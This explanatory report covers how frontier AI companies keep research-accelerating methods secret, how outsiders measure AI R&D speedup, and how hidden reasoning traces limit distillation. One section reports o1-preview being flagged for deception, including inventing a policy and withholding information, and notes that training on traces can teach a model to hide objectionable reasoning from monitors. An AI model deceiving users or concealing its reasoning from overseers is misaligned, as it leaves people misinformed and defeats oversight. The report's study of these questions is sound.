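# Competitive secrecy about methods that speed up AI research

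## What is kept secret, and what outsiders are trying to measure

Competitive secrecy in AI research means withholding methods so that rival companies cannot copy them. It matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the methods they withhold improve their products. Others speed up the research itself, and keeping those secret has the side effect of making it harder for outsiders to judge how quickly a company's models are improving.

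After studying internal data at Anthropic for a few months, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) covered the finding the same day. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential passages before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

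### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers build a model. Staff first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want the model to learn. The model then goes through pretraining, where it processes billions or trillions of examples and learns general patterns from them. A pretraining run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so mistakes are expensive.

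Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the reward needs no human judge. Developers have also trained models to work through a problem in writing before answering. This writing is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

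The developer alternates training and testing until the model meets its specifications. It then connects the model to other software, such as search tools and safety filters, and deploys it to customers or only to its own staff. A model that a company uses itself but has not released to the public is called an internal model. The company may release it later or never.

Developers can improve any of these steps. Better filtering lets a model learn more from each example. A change to the model's design may shorten the pretraining run needed for the same result, and better practice problems may do the same for reinforcement learning. Quicker tests let researchers drop a bad idea sooner. A model's training recipe is the developer's full set of choices about data, algorithms, settings and the order of steps. Improvements to the recipe raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability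 the developer gets from a given amount of computation. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers". A change that reaches the old result with half the computation is a multiplier of two.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research that produces a recipe into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and preparing data. Running a large one means spreading it across many machines, watching for signs of failure and sometimes making repairs while it runs. Developers use research tooling for all of this: in-house software, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) and systems for managing experiments. They can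 add an internal model to the tooling as soon as it works, well before any customer has access to it. A better recipe improves the next model, but better tooling helps staff find better recipes faster, so it benefits every model after that.

### Method, magnitude and model

A developer that has found a faster way of working can separately disclose or withhold the method, the size of the gain, and the resulting model.

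A developer can withhold a method by keeping the recipe or the tooling confidential. This is meant to lengthen the imitation lag, the time between the developer's first use of a method and a rival's use of it or an equivalent. The developer can also withhold the size of the speedup, or keep the model internal, which leaves outsiders with nothing to test. Bengio and colleagues say the public and policymakers know especially little about how companies develop, evaluate and use internal models.

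Companies disclose some of the three without the others. Every commercial release gives customers access to a model while most of its recipe stays private. A release still leaks something, because rivals can use the model's outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues explain that distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, since it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it spreads existing abilities cheaply. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Reasoning traces are good training data for distillation, and OpenAI withheld the raw traces of o1, its first reasoning model, partly for competitive reasons.

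The size of a gain is harder to separate from the method that produced it. In principle a company could publish only the size, and a bare ratio such as "twice as fast" would give rivals very little, but proving the claim can reveal the method. Suppose a developer changes how it filters its pretraining data, and the next run reaches the old result with half the computation. The most convincing evidence would be training curves from before and after the change, with a note of everything that differed between the runs. A sceptic needs the note to rule out other sources of the gain, such as test questions that had slipped into the training data, but a competitor who reads it learns what to try. Even without an explanation, a curve would show competitors that pretraining still has large gains to offer, which is useful to know when each experiment is expensive.

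Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it examine: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute spent in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of speedup from AI, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Nearly every item would help someone estimate the pace of research at Anthropic. A competitor could also infer from the split of training compute between domains where Anthropic expects returns.

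Anthropic had faced the same problem in April. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually large gains over its predecessors, attributed the gains the company could identify to human research, not to help from AI. Anthropic had interviewed the people responsible and called those interviews its most direct evidence, but also the part of its case it could least prove in public, because proof would mean describing "research-sensitive" work. Secrecy about methods can therefore weaken the public case for a reassuring claim, that AI is not yet driving the acceleration, as easily as the case for the opposite claim.

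In its risk report on the same model, Anthropic said it removed text either because it might help people misuse AI or because it would reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information to a degree that the public benefit did not justify. Only the second reason concerns competitive secrecy, and the company itself weighs the commercial harm of disclosure against the public benefit.

### How outsiders measure the pace

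Outsiders judge the pace of progress mainly from the test scores of released models. Any single benchmark (a standard set of test problems) stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it, so analysts combine many into a capability index, which puts models on a common scale. A widely used one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores about 162.5. The top score among public models from any company therefore rose by about 12.5 points in ten months, or roughly 15 points a year. The scores are estimates, and the range for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, runs from about 159 to 165, so a comparison over a month or two means little.

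The slope of such a line is the pace of improvement. A developer's research speedup is its slope in one period divided by its slope in an earlier one, or how many times faster its models are improving. The speedup alone doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI, because the slope would also steepen if the company bought more chips or its human researchers had a very good year.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* collects Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, which show how much a speedup depends on the choice of periods. If the faster period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speedup of 1.86. If it begins with the next version, Opus 4.6, the same models and scores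 give a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, a speedup of 4.28. A speedup without a stated baseline is close to meaningless, and a steep slope over a few months may reflect one good model rather than a new trend.

Outsiders can use public data to detect acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the record of four capability measures, some with steady growth and some with accelerating growth, and checked which best predicted results held back from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper traced to the arrival of reasoning models. Public data are far less useful for working out how much of a later speedup AI itself has caused. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit for the speedup at Anthropic are among the redacted passages.

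### Three things that "faster" can mean

Reports from inside the companies are often about something other than research speedup. If engineers work ten times faster, the laboratory's research output grows by a smaller factor, and the rate at which its models improve grows by a smaller factor still.

Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-hour project writing code and half on other work, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. If an AI tool makes only the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other work would still take five hours.

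That example assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, people write more code when it takes less effort. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to allow for this, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with the analysis. Anthropic had announced that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the proportions were strictly fixed and coding were half the work, code output could at most double. Kwa therefore used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to the power of its share in the work and multiplies the results. If coding is half the work and AI helps with nothing else, output per researcher rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

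This figure of 2.8 measures personal productivity. Research output, the amount of research the whole company gets done, rises by less, because experiments need computation as well as people, and a faster researcher still waits for the chips. Kwa takes a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which labour counts with an exponent of 0.55 and compute with 0.45. If compute stays the same, 2.8 times the labour then gives about 1.8 times the research output. (That this matches the result of the ten-hour project is a coincidence.)

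Models improve partly because developers find better algorithms and partly because they spend more computation on training. Better research affects only the algorithms, so Cotra estimates that for AI to double the pace of improvement through research, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The upper figure fits a case where algorithms normally supply half of the growth, so tripling that half doubles the total. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, which Cotra puts at four to nine times after widening the range a little for uncertainty. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes an even larger speedup. Cotra settles on a tenfold speedup of labour, calls the figure very uncertain, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report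 about twelvefold. Tenfold here means doing ten days' work in one day, which is worth more than ten colleagues because ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

Kwa's figures shrink quickly when carried through the same steps in the other direction. Eight times as much code becomes 2.8 times the work per researcher, then 1.8 times the research output, and finally models that improve perhaps 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. The exponents are guesses, and AI may well help with more than code, which would raise every figure after the first. Still, an employee who reports a tenfold gain and an evaluator who finds a twofold one may both be right, because they may be measuring different steps.

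They may also both be wrong, since personal productivity is hard to measure. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave little weight to the company's staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Code counts are also unreliable. In data from that experiment, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code has been inflated by a factor of 1.8, near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher falls to around two. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful code that nobody would have bothered to write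 by hand. Kwa thinks Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of this.

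## Why a faster way of doing research is worth keeping secret

Economists distinguish product innovations, which change what a firm sells, from process innovations, which change how it works. Rivals can buy a product and take it apart, but they learn much less about a better way of making it, because customers don't see how it is made. For an AI company, a chatbot is a product, and the processes include the training recipe behind it and the research tooling that helped staff find that recipe.

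### Secrecy and patents in older industries

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of American manufacturing how firms hold on to the profits from a new idea. Respondents described what was typical of their industry, so nobody had to give away their own firm's practices. They scored six means of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), with these averages:

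| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Executives trusted secrecy more than patents to protect new processes, but less than patents to protect new products. Levin and colleagues attribute this to how visible each kind of innovation is. A firm wants to advertise a better product and sell it, which lets competitors study it, but it has no such reason to advertise a better process.

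A patent applicant also has to publish a description of the invention. Executives saw this as a bigger drawback for processes than for products, though they worried most that competitors could legally "invent around" a patent. Patents worked best in chemicals, probably because it is easy to check whether two molecules are the same. In semiconductors and computers, process patents scored only 3.2 and 3.3. A patent on a training method would probably work no better, because rivals would infringe it inside their own data centres, where the patent holder can't look.

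Respondents scored lead time and learning (getting better through practice) higher than secrecy for both kinds of innovation. But for processes, those who rated secrecy highly also tended to rate lead time and learning highly, which makes sense if secrecy is partly a way to make a lead last.

Secrecy rated even higher in a later survey. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports 1994 responses from 1,478 American manufacturing research laboratories, which estimated the share of their innovations that each means of protection had effectively protected. Secrecy averaged about 51% for both products and processes. Patents averaged 35% for products and 23% for processes, while lead time averaged 53% and 38%.

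Both surveys record opinions and are decades old. Levin and colleagues also left out firms without publicly traded shares, which excludes most start-ups, for which patents may matter more. The surveys' numbers don't transfer to AI, but the explanation that outsiders can see less of a method than of a product probably does, since a customer who uses a model through the internet sees even less of how the developer made it than someone who takes apart a machine.

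### Why a developer can't easily sell the method

A developer with a better method could in principle license it to everyone else for a fee. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the main obstacle in 1962. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay.

A rival offered a better way of filtering data will want proof before it pays, and a convincing demonstration would probably show its researchers enough to build their own version. A confidentiality agreement helps, but researchers can't forget what they have seen, and it is hard to show later that an idea came from the demonstration. Proving a research speedup publicly would probably also reveal enough for others to copy it. When the buyer is a direct competitor, the fee would also have to compensate the seller for speeding up that competitor's research.

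A company can protect a faster research method as a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it must take reasonable measures to keep the method secret, and the method must have economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. The European Union adopted a similar definition of a trade secret that year. The company doesn't have to register the secret, and protection has no fixed end date. But the law only forbids improper ways of getting the secret, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of confidence. A rival that discovers the same method independently, or works it out from a product it bought, may use it freely.

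A developer that publishes a method can't make it secret again, and a court may refuse to protect a method if the developer was careless about who had access to it. The developer can still show a secret method to people who have agreed to keep it confidential, so an outside evaluator can examine material that the public never sees.

### What a head start is worth

The value of a secret method depends on how much it helps and how long rivals go without it. Suppose two developers start level, and one begins to improve s times as fast as before while the other keeps the old pace. The imitation lag is t months. If progress is counted in months at the old pace, the faster developer makes s × t months of progress during the lag and the rival makes t. The lead is the difference:

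lead = (s − 1) × t

If a method doubles a developer's pace and a rival gets it six months later, the developer makes twelve months of progress at the old pace while the rival makes six. The developer ends up ahead by six months of old-pace progress.

The rival then adopts the method and doubles its pace too. It needs three months to reach the point where the developer stood when the lag ended, but the developer has moved further ahead by then. The rival stays three months behind until it finds an advantage of its own or the developer slows down. In general, the calendar delay is t × (1 − 1/s), where t is the imitation lag and s is the factor by which the method speeds up research. This delay is always shorter than the lag. A method that raises the pace by only 20%, kept secret for the same six months, leaves the rival one month behind.

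The lead is larger if the gain compounds, for example because each better model helps with the research for the next one. Say the developer's pace doubles at first and then rises by another 10% each month. After six months it has made progress that would have taken about 15.4 months at the old pace. Its lead over a rival still working at that pace is 9.4 months, compared with six if its pace had only doubled. Even if the rival then learns the method and starts the same climb from the beginning, the lead keeps growing, to about 21 months after another half-year.

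The 10% figure is made up, and the example probably overstates the benefit of secrecy. A rival can often use the leader's released models in its own research, so it needn't start from scratch. Discoveries also get harder to find. Still, compounding is no longer a remote possibility. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) noted in April that frontier companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research than rivals can. It called the gains at that time "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected them to grow within a few years. Seven months later, METR attributed the doubled pace at Anthropic mostly to AI.

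In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, which are improvements that give the same result with less computation. Many are small, around 1.2, some are around 2, and occasionally one is around 10. If the multipliers work independently of each other, a rival that lacks five multipliers of 1.2 needs about 2.5 times as much computation for the same result. At the Council on Foreign Relations two months later, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". That figure is plausible, since a single multiplier of 1.2 would save about $167 million on a billion-dollar training run.

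Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument about countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the algorithmic secrets then under development to be as useful as having ten to a hundred times as much computing power. If they leaked, an American lead in chips would matter far less. He thought the leading laboratories guarded these secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up would, and expected the key breakthroughs to reach China within a year or two unless security improved.

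A leak may not close the gap between companies with more and less computing power. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), bring larger gains at larger scale, so a company with ten times the computing power would get more out of the same secret. The best-funded companies also learn from others by reading the academic literature and copying from open models. These points weaken the claim that secrecy keeps the leaders ahead of companies with far fewer chips. They matter less among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have enough computing power to use a good idea at once.

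### When the product is itself a research tool

A model that can do AI research is both a product and a research process. If a developer sells access to it, competitors can use it to develop their own next model. The sale gives them part of the developer's research tooling, even if they learn nothing about how the developer trained it.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, held in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Limited computing power came up in 10, because a chip can't run experiments while it is serving customers.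 One participant thought $100,000 of computation might replace $1 million of researchers' pay.

In 10 interviews, participants said that financial pressure encourages companies to release their models. A start-up founder argued that holding a model back is expensive for a company that has to raise billions every year and show investors growing revenue. Some participants also expected secrets to get out through leaks and a culture of boasting. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited some of the 25 participants through personal contacts, so the proportions are weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. The participants' reasons are more informative, and they suggest that a company could compromise by selling a weaker or later version of a model and keeping the strongest one for its own researchers.

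### How methods leak

Secrecy only delays imitation. Levin and colleagues found that in 74 of 129 industries, the median executive thought a competitor could duplicate a typical unpatented new process within a year. Major unpatented processes took longer, most often one to three years. In most industries, copying also cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research.

Executives rated independent research as the best way to learn about a competitor's process, at an average of 4.76 on the seven-point scale. Publications and technical meetings scored 4.07 and hiring the innovator's researchers 4.02. But in the 43 industries where personal contact mattered most, hiring scored 5.1 and conversations with the innovator's employees 4.8. AI seems closer to that group than to the average, since a few companies compete for the same researchers.

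Epoch AI describes similar routes in AI, where researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct methods from public information. It also suggests a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running barrier that others soon broke after one person had done it. Once a company shows that something is possible, its rivals know it is worth attempting.

Rivals that learn about a new method still have to do their own experiments and training. Epoch AI notes that even a rival that understood the method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. Before that, it has to find out which details matter. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI have spent much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, so they still needed to experiment despite whatever they learned from others. In a well-known case, a small academic team came close to reproducing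 AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

Staff moves are harder for a developer to control. California, where many AI companies have offices, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave may use their general skill and experience but may not take documents or disclose trade secrets. That distinction is hard to draw when the secret is a fact that fits in one sentence, such as that an expensive approach failed. A researcher can take that knowledge to a new job without copying any files, and it may save the new employer months.

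xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tested this boundary in September 2025 when it sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. It alleged that OpenAI had hired away employees to get at its trade secrets, including source code. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint, with permission to file a new version, because it said a good deal about what departing employees had done and too little about misconduct by OpenAI itself. Hiring people who know a rival's secrets isn't enough to make a company liable for taking them. The ruling also took five months, and it settled only whether that version of the case could proceed. A court may still award damages years later, but it can't do much to preserve a lead of a few months.

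Outright theft is easier to prosecute once someone discovers it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in 2022, Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. Outsiders can't tell how much such thefts add to the ordinary flow of ideas, because court cases reveal only the ones that investigators find.

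### How long the lag is in AI

The best-documented case is the reasoning model. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first o1 model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts the gap at 130 days. DeepSeek may also have needed only about a tenth of the computation that o1 took, according to Epoch AI, which calls its o1 figure a speculative guess.

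The four months between the two releases only roughly approximate the imitation lag, because both companies were using their methods before they released anything. The true lag may have been longer if OpenAI had a long private head start, or shorter if DeepSeek had already made substantial progress by September, in which case its work also owed less to imitation.

For other methods, outsiders usually have to rely on the gap between proprietary models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Raschka measures this gap by counting the days since a public proprietary model first matched the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind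 when its weights were released a month earlier, and the gap grew only because time passed.

Most other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its capability index for the first part of 2026, up from around three in an October 2025 estimate listed on its *Open-weight models* page. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model at least six months behind in hacking skills in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already reported a slightly lower range, finding that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, trailed by four months on narrow hacking tasks and seven on longer ones.

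Sources disagree on whether open-weight models are further behind closed ones in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test data were public, and eight to ten months where they were private. One likely reason is that some developers tune their models to well-known tests, which would make the gap on public tests look too small.

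None of these figures measures the lag of a single method. A model's quality depends on many methods and on how much computing power its developer could afford. Epoch AI guesses that Chinese and open-weight models have stayed a fairly constant distance behind because the gap in computing power has also stayed fairly constant. If so, their developers might be several months behind even if they knew every secret. A rival can also close the gap without learning the secret, through distillation or a different method that works as well.

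In the lead-time model, a method that doubles the pace of research and stays secret for six months leaves a rival only three calendar months behind. A three-month gap in quality can therefore exist even when secrets last much longer. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a comparison of public releases leaves out that part of the lead.

The gap also changes as companies overtake each other. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, open models were gaining on GPT-4 by late 2023, but OpenAI pulled ahead again with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024. By then OpenAI had already shown its first reasoning models, so the next advance depended on a different method.

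The evidence fits an imitation lag of several months to perhaps a year for a big idea that rivals know exists. There is hardly any evidence on small multipliers and in-house tools. Nobody announces them, and rivals may not know there is anything to copy. Such methods could stay secret much longer, although a competitor may also find something equivalent without knowing it has caught up.

### The case for sharing

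Secrecy has drawbacks, some of them for the company that keeps the secret. Researchers enjoy publishing, and papers build their reputation with future employers, so a company that forbids it may have to pay more or lose people. The company also loses the improvements that outsiders would have made. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg gave outside improvements as one of several reasons for Meta to release its models openly.

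The industry as a whole loses more. Technological advances often build on earlier ones, so Levin and colleagues warn that strong protection of individual advances can slow overall progress. They cite the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, whose rapid progress might have been impossible if firms had been able to protect their ideas strongly. Secrecy also makes companies repeat each other's work, including the failures. In AI, a failed experiment may use a great deal of computation, and five developers may each run it.

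Duplicated work can still be useful. One executive told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help the firm's own research in other areas. And if rivals could copy everything at once, a company would have less reason to pay for expensive research. The net effect of secrecy on society is hard to judge, and it may well differ between a small training trick and a method that speeds up all later research.

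The choice looks simpler for a single company at the frontier. It shares the burden of duplicated work with its competitors, and it can read what they publish while keeping its own best methods secret. If it published those methods, everyone would benefit, but it alone would give up its lead. Openness therefore tends to suit a company that is behind, which has less of an advantage to lose and more to gain from outside help.

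Recent behaviour fits this only loosely. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out, and named DeepSeek as a reason. By April 2026 Meta seemed to be backing away from Zuckerberg's position, though it apparently still planned to offer open versions of its next models eventually. Meta was not in the lead at the time, so it must have had some other reason, perhaps the cost of giving away models that are increasingly expensive to train.

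The need to recruit researchers does not seem to have forced the secretive companies to open up either. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and thinks that the richest laboratories probably have the best talent. Some of that pay may compensate researchers for not being able to publish, in which case these wealthy companies have decided that secrecy is worth the expense.

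## Hiding reasoning traces

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 but hid nearly all of the model's reasoning traces. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced the model, included only a few traces as examples. It explained that reinforcement learning had taught the model to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American secondary-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while the full version of o1 solved 74%. A competitor trying to explain the improvement would have looked at the traces first.

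### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI wrote that it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor the trace. It explained only the monitoring in detail. Staff who can read a model's reasoning may notice, for example, that the model is trying to manipulate a user. But this monitoring works only if OpenAI doesn't train the trace, because a model that loses reward for objectionable reasoning may learn to write something more agreeable instead. An untrained trace can contain text that breaks the company's rules, and OpenAI did not want customers to see such text.

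OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "competitive advantage." In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024), a software developer, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training models on reasoning it had invested in. A later essay, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, gives the same interpretation. Willison disliked the decision to hide the reasoning because people who build on a model want to know how it handled their prompt.

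ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of o1's reasoning trace. Customers who connected their own software to o1 through OpenAI's programming interface, or API, saw no summary, though they paid for every hidden token (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI advised them to leave room for about 25,000 reasoning tokens per prompt, so most of the text they paid for could be hidden. To partly make up for hiding the trace, OpenAI trained the model to repeat useful ideas from it in the answer.

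OpenAI (2024) described an early attempt at monitoring in its system card for o1. GPT-4o checked o1-preview's traces and answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts for deception, and flagged 0.17% of them. In about half of the flagged cases, o1-preview had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small test set, so the true rate may be rather different. Still, OpenAI was using the traces for monitoring, the purpose it had given.

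### How distillation works

A developer that wants to copy a stronger model's skills sends that model, called the teacher, a set of prompts, often mathematics or programming problems. It saves the answers, along with the traces if the teacher's owner shows them, and may throw out examples with wrong answers. It turns each remaining example into a single text, with the prompt first, then any trace, then the answer. The developer then fine-tunes its own model, the student, to continue each prompt as the teacher did.

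The student learns one token at a time. At every position it gives a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's actual token more likely. The quantity that training tries to reduce is called the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer, and p is the student's probability for each token, given everything before it. A token to which the student assigned a 50% probability adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 1% adds about 4.6.

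Suppose the prompt is 37 × 24. If the student is trained only on the answer, 888, the loss has a few terms, and the student can reduce them by memorising the answer, which won't help with 38 × 24. A trace might contain the steps 37 × 20 = 740, 37 × 4 = 148 and 740 + 148 = 888. Training on the trace adds loss terms for each intermediate result, which comes from a small calculation that is also used in other problems.

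The student also learns to write out the steps before it answers. Suppose it has a 1% chance of guessing the product outright but an 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right. If it writes the steps down, it reaches the correct answer about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). These percentages are invented, but a student can gain a lot from a trace in this way without learning any new facts.

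Traces also save a rival much of the work of developing the teacher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, a 2,000-token trace with a wrong answer receives a single penalty, which doesn't identify the tokens that caused the failure. A student that imitates a good trace of the same length gets feedback on all 2,000 tokens. The teacher's developer had to score a vast number of attempts to find good ways of reasoning, and a rival with the traces can skip most of that search.

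### Experiments with visible traces

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that training small models on a stronger model's reasoning traces can work much better than training them directly with reinforcement learning. Along with R1, which has 671 billion parameters, it released six models with between 1.5 and 70 billion, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, close to OpenAI's figure for o1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without R1's traces, solved only 47.0%.

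Later that month a Stanford-led team published s1, a 32-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on just 1,000 problems with traces from a Google Gemini model, whose reasoning was visible at the time. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the team also made it reason for longer. The test has only 30 problems, but the gain is too large to be luck. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the traces probably taught the model to make better use of what it had learned in pretraining. If so, a rival needs a good base model before distillation can help much.

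Small distilled models don't copy all of their teacher's abilities equally well. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) compares R1 with its smallest distilled version. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 91.6% and the small model 81.4%. On JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, they scored 87.1% and 32.6%. A company that looked only at the MATH500 results would think the much smaller model had copied most of R1's ability.

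Distillation may not transfer some skills at all. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined puzzles that require searching through many possible assignments, some of which lead to dead ends. With every model design in the study, student models learned to write sentences that looked like the teacher's checks, including the final verdicts, but the verdicts no longer depended on the evidence. For such tasks, a rival that has the traces may still need to do its own reinforcement learning.

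### Copying a model that hides its traces

OpenAI's decision did not keep people from distilling o1. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a story AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One of the papers, from November 2024, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. OpenAI had announced o1-preview two months earlier.

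Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech ran a more controlled test. Their teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that shows only answers and short summaries. They used examples of full reasoning from a helper model to learn how to reconstruct plausible traces for the teacher's answers. The weak helper was R1's smallest distilled version, and the strong helper was R1 itself. They then fine-tuned two small students, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, on different kinds of material.

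| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student as it was) | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| The weak helper's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Reconstructed traces, weak helper | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
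| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as helper | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |

Hiding the traces worked against simple copying. Both student models got worse when they trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and in most cases the summaries made them even worse. A typical summary describes a calculation without carrying it out, so a student that imitates it probably learns to do the same.

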